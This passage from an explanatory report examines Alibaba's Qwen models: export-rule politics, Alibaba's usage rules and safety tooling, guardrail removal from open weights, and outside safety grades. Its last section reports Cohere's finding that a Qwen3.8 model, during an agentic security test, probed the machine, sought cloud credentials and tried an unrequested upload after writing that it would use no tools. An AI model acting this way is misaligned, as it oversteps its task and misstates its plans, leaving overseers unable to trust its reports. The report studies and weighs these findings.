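The draft may have persuaded Alibaba to keep Qwen4-Max closed, though this is conjecture and no source reports it. Qwen4-Max has 2.4 trillion parameters, which puts it above the reported size threshold. Under the draft, Alibaba can sell access to the model worldwide without a licence, but publishing the weights would require extra paperwork now and perhaps a licence later. Alibaba launched the model the day after the comment period closed, when nobody outside government knew what the final rules would be. Given its history, Alibaba might well have preferred to wait for those rules before deciding whether to publish the weights.

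There are good reasons to doubt that the draft had much influence on Alibaba's decision. Moonshot published an even larger model nineteen days after the draft appeared, so the new procedure did not prevent such releases. MiniMax and DeepSeek completed the procedure within a week. Alibaba had also kept three earlier Max models closed before any draft existed, and it opened Qwen3.8-Max in August, when it already knew that officials were discussing restrictions. The draft may have slightly encouraged a decision that was already easy.

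If Alibaba expected strict controls, that could even have hastened the August release, because the ministry might exempt models that were already public. This is also conjecture, and Moonshot's launch is enough to explain the timing.

### State strategy or company choice?

Some American analysts see a national strategy behind the open releases. USCC's *Two Loops* (2026), from a commission that advises Congress on China, argues that China is pursuing leadership in AI through "ubiquitous adoption and iteration" rather than one breakthrough model. American companies have more computing power and their best closed models remain ahead, the argument goes, but China can compete by making good models cheap and easy to adapt, so that factories, start-ups and foreign governments build on them and improve them. FDD's *Beijing Grapples With Controlling Its Domestic AI Sector* (2026), from a hawkish Washington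 think tank, also describes an "open-source strategy" aimed at global diffusion. On this view, Beijing doesn't need to order particular releases. It sets the direction, companies learn that openness is patriotic, and the country gains even if any one developer loses money.

This account explains why the encouragement has been so consistent and why the draft makes open releases easier. But the state can benefit from a policy it didn't cause, and the USCC itself calls it "an open question" whether the approach is a strategic preference or an adaptation to necessity.

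Ordinary business motives could explain Alibaba's decision. BOFIT (2026), the Bank of Finland's institute for emerging economies, says Chinese developers in general share Tsai's motive of selling cloud services to users of free models. The timing also suggests that the company made its own choice. Alibaba released Qwen-7B openly two years before the AI Plus opinions and about two weeks after Meta, an American company with no Chinese policy to follow, released Llama 2 for commercial use. Policy may also have followed the companies. The Carnegie Endowment (2024) traced earlier Chinese rules on algorithms and synthetic media to people including mid-level officials, academics, and policy researchers at the big technology platforms. If open-source policy developed similarly, the State Council may have been endorsing what Alibaba and others were already doing.

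Company choice better explains which models Alibaba opens and when, while the strategic account better explains why officials in Beijing haven't stopped it. They could still do so. The harshest option they discussed in the summer would have kept the most capable future models in China. If they had chosen it, Alibaba could not have published another model like Qwen3.8-Max, even with a strong business case.

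## What does Alibaba say about safety, and what have outsiders found?

The draft export rules are partly about misuse, and Alibaba has its own rules on that subject. Alibaba's *Model Governance*, a page on the company's website, lists six principles for developing AI: people-centricity, inclusion and integrity, privacy protection, safety and reliability, trustworthiness and controllability, and open co-governance. Alibaba promises to apply them from a model's first design through its real-world use. Most large developers have a similar list, and it seems hard to check a model for people-centricity.

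Alibaba's rules for users are more specific. They ban using Qwen to exploit children, promote violence or terrorism, commit fraud, spread disinformation or help traffickers. Users may not identify people by their faces without explicit consent, or infer the emotions of workers and students unless the law permits it. In medicine, law and finance, a qualified professional must review Qwen's output on high-risk decisions before it is final. Users also may not interfere with power grids or voting machines.

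Alibaba enforces these rules through automated checks, human reviewers and reports from users. It may warn offenders, remove content, limit their accounts or go to court, and it can end their access for serious or repeated violations.

The list does not mention biological or chemical weapons, or writing malicious software, although the bans on promoting violence and bypassing security safeguards would cover some of this. Other developers usually address such dangers in a safety framework, a published document in which they state which dangerous capabilities they test for and what they will do if they find them. Alibaba had not published one by July 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026).

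In December 2024, Alibaba and 16 other Chinese companies signed voluntary safety pledges drawn up by the country's AI industry alliance. The pledges include keeping a safety team and attacking their own models before release to find weaknesses. Alibaba was not among the 16 companies that first signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the Seoul summit in May 2024. Those companies agreed to define risks so severe that they would not develop or release a model if they could not reduce those risks. Zhipu, now called Z.ai, was the only Chinese company in that group.

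### Qwen3Guard

Alibaba also gives away Qwen3Guard, a set of small models that label a user's prompts to another model, or that model's answers, as safe, controversial or unsafe. The controversial label lets a homework app block material that an app for crime novelists would allow. The categories include violence, sexual content, self-harm and politically sensitive topics, so the tool covers some of what China's content rules cover, as well as dangers that also concern people in other countries.

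Qwen trained the tool on 1.19 million labelled examples and released it in three sizes, the largest with eight billion parameters, according to the Instant Consumer Technology Team's *Inside Qwen’s Midnight Release*. One variant, Guard-Stream, checks an answer token by token as the other model writes it, so an app can stop a harmful answer mid-sentence. At launch, Qwen reported leading results on English, Chinese and multilingual safety tests. Those are the developer's own results, and they measure agreement with labelled examples, which is easier than catching people who deliberately try to get past the filter.

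### Rules for accounts, and models without accounts

Suppose a gang uses Qwen to write messages from a fake bank. If it uses Alibaba's app or API, Alibaba may notice the pattern and close the account. If it downloads Qwen3.8-27B and runs it on its own computer, Alibaba never sees the messages and has no account to close. The fraud is illegal, but it doesn't breach the model's licence, because Apache 2.0 doesn't restrict what people use the model for. The gang also doesn't have to run Qwen3Guard. Alibaba's prohibitions refer to "Qwen products and service", which may not cover downloaded copies.

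Alibaba trains Qwen models to refuse certain requests, so the downloaded models come with some protection. But people who have the weights can retrain the model, and *Qwen Political Bias Persists in Uncensored Models* (Mills, 2026) reports that others have already published Qwen versions with these guardrails removed.

Alibaba can probably do more to police misuse of its largest open model, Qwen3.8-Max, than of its smaller ones. Most users will rent it from a hosting company, which can suspend a customer just as Alibaba can. Alibaba could also write rules against misuse into the separate licences that the bigger hosts need, though nobody has reported that it does. The laptop-sized models, which Alibaba opens most freely, are the hardest to police once released, but they are also less capable.

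Open weights make the models easier to study, too. The anoni.net community's *Measurements of censorship and code security gaps in China's open-weight Qwen models* (2026) describes two examples from October. One company, Interpretic AI, asked Qwen3.8-27B political questions in Chinese to measure how often it censored itself, then published a version without the censorship. Another, Hirundo, reported that Qwen3-Coder writes more or less secure code depending on which client the developer names in the instructions. If that is right, it matters to anyone using the model for sensitive work. Both companies publish modified Qwen models, so they benefit when people find fault with the originals. By 1 November, the anoni.net community had found no independent replication and no response from the Qwen team.

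### What Alibaba says it removed from Qwen4-Max

A developer can make a downloadable model safer by leaving dangerous material out of its training data, because users can strip out refusals more easily than they can restore knowledge the model never had. The best-known public test of this idea is *Deep Ignorance*, a study by the non-profit lab EleutherAI and the British government's AI Security Institute, which Fortune covered in *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons* (2025). The researchers filtered risky biology out of the data and trained models of about seven billion parameters from scratch. The filtered models did about as well as unfiltered ones on other subjects, and they stayed ignorant of the dangerous material even after 10,000 steps of retraining on it. They could still use dangerous information supplied in the prompt, so a filtered model is less safe with a search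 engine than without one.

Alibaba says it did something similar with Qwen4-Max, for hacking rather than biology. Jornal Económico's *Alibaba lança novo modelo de inteligência artificial com reforço da cibersegurança* (2026) reports that the company filtered the training data to remove offensive abilities but keep defensive ones, such as finding and repairing software flaws. Stan adds that Alibaba gave the model extra safety training to reduce chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. According to Al-Eqtisadiah's *علي بابا تكشف عن نموذج ذكاء اصطناعي جديد مع تحسينات للسلامة* (2026), Alibaba also included security checks alongside the coding tests in training so that the model would write code with fewer vulnerabilities.

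The data filter would survive open release better than safety training, because it affects what the model knows. Safety training mostly affects how the model behaves, and retraining can undo that. Alibaba's description therefore suggests that the protection against weapons of mass destruction is more fragile than the cyber filter. The cyber filter has a different problem because attackers and defenders need many of the same skills. For example, finding a flaw in a bank's software is a step toward either fixing it or exploiting it.

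For now the question is hypothetical because Qwen4-Max is closed. It has the most safety measures of any Qwen model but needs them least, since Alibaba can watch how customers use it and suspend those who misuse it. The Max model that anyone can download came out three months earlier, and Alibaba isn't known to have filtered its data in the same way. Deutscher (2026), in *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max with training, attention optimizations*, reports that the promised smaller Qwen4 models will use the same technologies as Qwen4-Max, but that could refer only to the architecture. If Alibaba also trains them on the filtered data, the protection will reach people who download them.

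Outsiders can't yet tell how well the filter worked. Stan gives several coding scores for Qwen4-Max but no safety scores. A useful test would compare Qwen4-Max with Qwen3.8-Max on attack and defence tasks. If the filter worked as described, attack scores should have fallen, or at least risen much less than defence scores.

Alibaba hasn't explained its earlier filtering either. The *Alibaba Transparency Report*, published in December 2025 by the Stanford research centre CRFM, gives the company one point for each thing it discloses about building its models. On the first 16 questions, all about training data, Alibaba earned three points, two of them for describing data that other models had generated. The Qwen3 technical report says that Alibaba labelled more than 30 trillion tokens for qualities including safety and used the labels to help filter and mix the data. CRFM still gave no points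 for data processing, because the Qwen3 report doesn't describe the specific methods. It also doesn't say what data Alibaba removed because of the safety labels.

### A D- from the Future of Life Institute

The broadest outside assessment is an index by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on large-scale risks from technology. In July 2026 it graded nine AI companies on 37 indicators in six areas. The institute collected public documents and test results up to 3 June and sent each company a survey. Seven experts, including Stuart Russell of Berkeley and Yi Zeng of Renmin University in Beijing, then graded each company from A to F in each area, and the institute averaged their marks.

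Alibaba Cloud got a D-, scoring 0.87 out of 4.3. Z.ai is the closest comparison, and Anthropic had the highest overall score.

| Area | Alibaba Cloud | Z.ai | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | F | F | C+ |
| Current harms | C- | C- | B- |
| Safety frameworks | D- | D- | B- |
| Existential safety | F | F | D+ |
| Governance and accountability | D- | F | B |
| Information sharing | D | D | B+ |
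| Overall | D- (0.87) | D- (0.88) | C+ (2.66) |

The most serious grade is the F for risk assessment, which covers tests for dangerous capabilities, trials of whether a model helps people do harm, and access for outside testers before release. Alibaba may run such tests privately, but the reviewers could give little credit for work that outsiders can't see. The F for existential safety, which covers plans for controlling far more powerful systems, is less distinctive because six of the nine companies got one.

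The reviewers also wrote that Qwen did better than they had expected on safety benchmarks, and that Alibaba disclosed more than its peers about misalignment, meaning a model's tendency to act against its developers' intentions. They credited the company with two layers of safety work, one in the Qwen team and one in Alibaba's security team. Alibaba's C- for current harms was higher than Meta's D- and one step below the C that OpenAI and Google DeepMind received. The models therefore seem to behave reasonably well in ordinary use, and Alibaba's low overall grade is due more to missing tests, plans and disclosures.

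Alibaba scored 0.98 in the previous edition, in December 2025. The fall to 0.87 means little, because the letter grade stayed the same and the institute added two indicators between editions, one on major safety incidents and one on military use. Alibaba moved up from last of eight companies to sixth of nine because others did worse.

The method has weaknesses that affect Alibaba in particular. Alibaba did not answer the survey, so the reviewers had only public evidence and could not tell an unpublished safety practice from a missing one. Z.ai did answer and scored only a hundredth of a point higher, so not answering probably didn't lower Alibaba's score much. Two of the 37 indicators measure engagement with the institute itself: whether a company answered the survey, and whether it endorsed a 2025 statement on superintelligence that the institute organised. Another concerns protecting a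 model's safeguards from retraining, which is very difficult for any company that publishes its weights. The reviewers also decided for themselves how much each indicator counted, and the institute keeps their individual grades confidential.

Some of the institute's advice is generic. It tells Alibaba to publish a safety framework and to stop leaving safety to Chinese regulators, which it calls "complete passivity" as a strategy for very advanced systems. It gives Z.ai and DeepSeek the same two recommendations in identical words, which suggests that the reviewers were judging Chinese developers partly as a group. The recommendations could still be right, and a company of Alibaba's size could publish a framework if it wanted to.

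The index's evidence also stops in early June, before Qwen3.8-Max, Qwen3.8-Flash-Next and Qwen4-Max came out, so it doesn't show whether the new measures in Qwen4-Max deserve a better grade.

### The upload to Beijing

Cohere, a Canadian AI company, reported the most publicised finding about a Qwen model on 26 October 2026, in *Concerning behavior from a popular open-weight AI model*. It had been testing Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, the open model that Alibaba released in August as a preview of Qwen4's architecture, on a Microsoft benchmark in which a model does the work of a security analyst. Cohere asked the model for a rule that would detect someone downloading a malicious script with curl, a common file-transfer tool, and then running it.

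According to Constantin (2026), in *Cohere says Alibaba’s Qwen3.8 tried to upload a file to Beijing*, the model instead listed the files in a temporary folder, checked which transfer tools the machine had and read its network settings. It then tried to upload a short test string to a storage address on Alibaba Cloud in Beijing. Just before this, it had written in its reasoning that it would use no tools. Cohere had cut the test machine off from the internet, so the upload failed.

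Franzen (2026) points out in *Cohere's test caught an open source Qwen3.8 model trying to 'phone home'* that the string was fixed test text, with no secrets and none of the information the model had just gathered. Cohere saw the behaviour in fewer than one call in 100,000. The model wrote the rule correctly when Cohere ran the same prompt again, but with behaviour this rare, almost any single re-run would look normal. Cohere calculates that a service whose agents take ten million actions a week could see up to 100 such attempts.

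Cohere says it can't tell whether the behaviour was deliberate or left over from training. Training is much more likely to be the cause. AI agents practise on simulated computers, and Alibaba would naturally run its simulations on its own cloud. A model that had often saved files to a Beijing address in training might occasionally do so again. Adam Karvonen, an AI researcher, called the finding "overblown" and guessed at this explanation, Franzen reports. Researchers quoted by TechCrunch also favoured it, according to Bot Mutiny's *Cohere Says Alibaba's Qwen3.8 Model Tried to Upload a File* (2026). A deliberate spying tool would presumably steal something, and it would be odd to build one that sends a test message to its maker's own cloud.

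Other critics thought the model was just testing its detection rule. That explanation fits less well, because the rule was supposed to catch a download and the model attempted an upload.

Cohere ran further tests to find out what triggered the behaviour. It gave the model the beginning of its own earlier command and collected hundreds of continuations. In 23% to 36% of them, the model tried to reach the internal address from which cloud servers fetch temporary access keys. Once Cohere had added the option for saving a downloaded file, 92% of continuations contained a web address, compared with 4% before. That increase is to be expected, since a download command needs an address, but the share with an address on Cohere's watchlist also rose, from 0.5% to 23%. The most common of these was an Alibaba file service. Cohere had written most of each command, so these percentages don't show how often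 the model would do any of this unprompted. The 64 addresses the model produced also included Amazon and Microsoft servers, according to KIberblick's *Qwen3.8-Flash-Next* (2026).

The biggest gap is that Cohere published no comparable results for Llama, DeepSeek, OpenAI's open model or its own models. An American model might just as easily send test files to Amazon, and few people would report that as a security incident. Franzen also queried the Beijing storage address and got a reply that it didn't exist, though it may have existed when Cohere ran its test.

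Cohere has a commercial interest in the result. AsiaOne's *Alibaba AI model secretly tried to reach Beijing server in test* (2026) notes that Cohere sells "sovereign AI" to businesses and governments and competes with free models like Qwen. Cohere released the record of the incident and a script for repeating the follow-up tests, which let critics examine its evidence, but the record covers only one attempt.

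Even so, the finding weakens Tsai's claim at Wuzhen that running an open model in your own data centre keeps your data safe. The claim is true of a chatbot with no tools, which can't send data anywhere, but an agent that can run commands on an internet-connected machine might send data out by accident, even if the company owns the machine. The remedy is to let the agent contact only approved addresses, and to log what it does instead of trusting what it writes about its plans. A careful company would take these precautions with any model, including an American one.

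Alibaba had not replied to VentureBeat when the site published Franzen's article, and it was not immediately available to comment for the AsiaOne report. It could probably clear up much of the mystery by checking whether its training systems ever used that address in Beijing.
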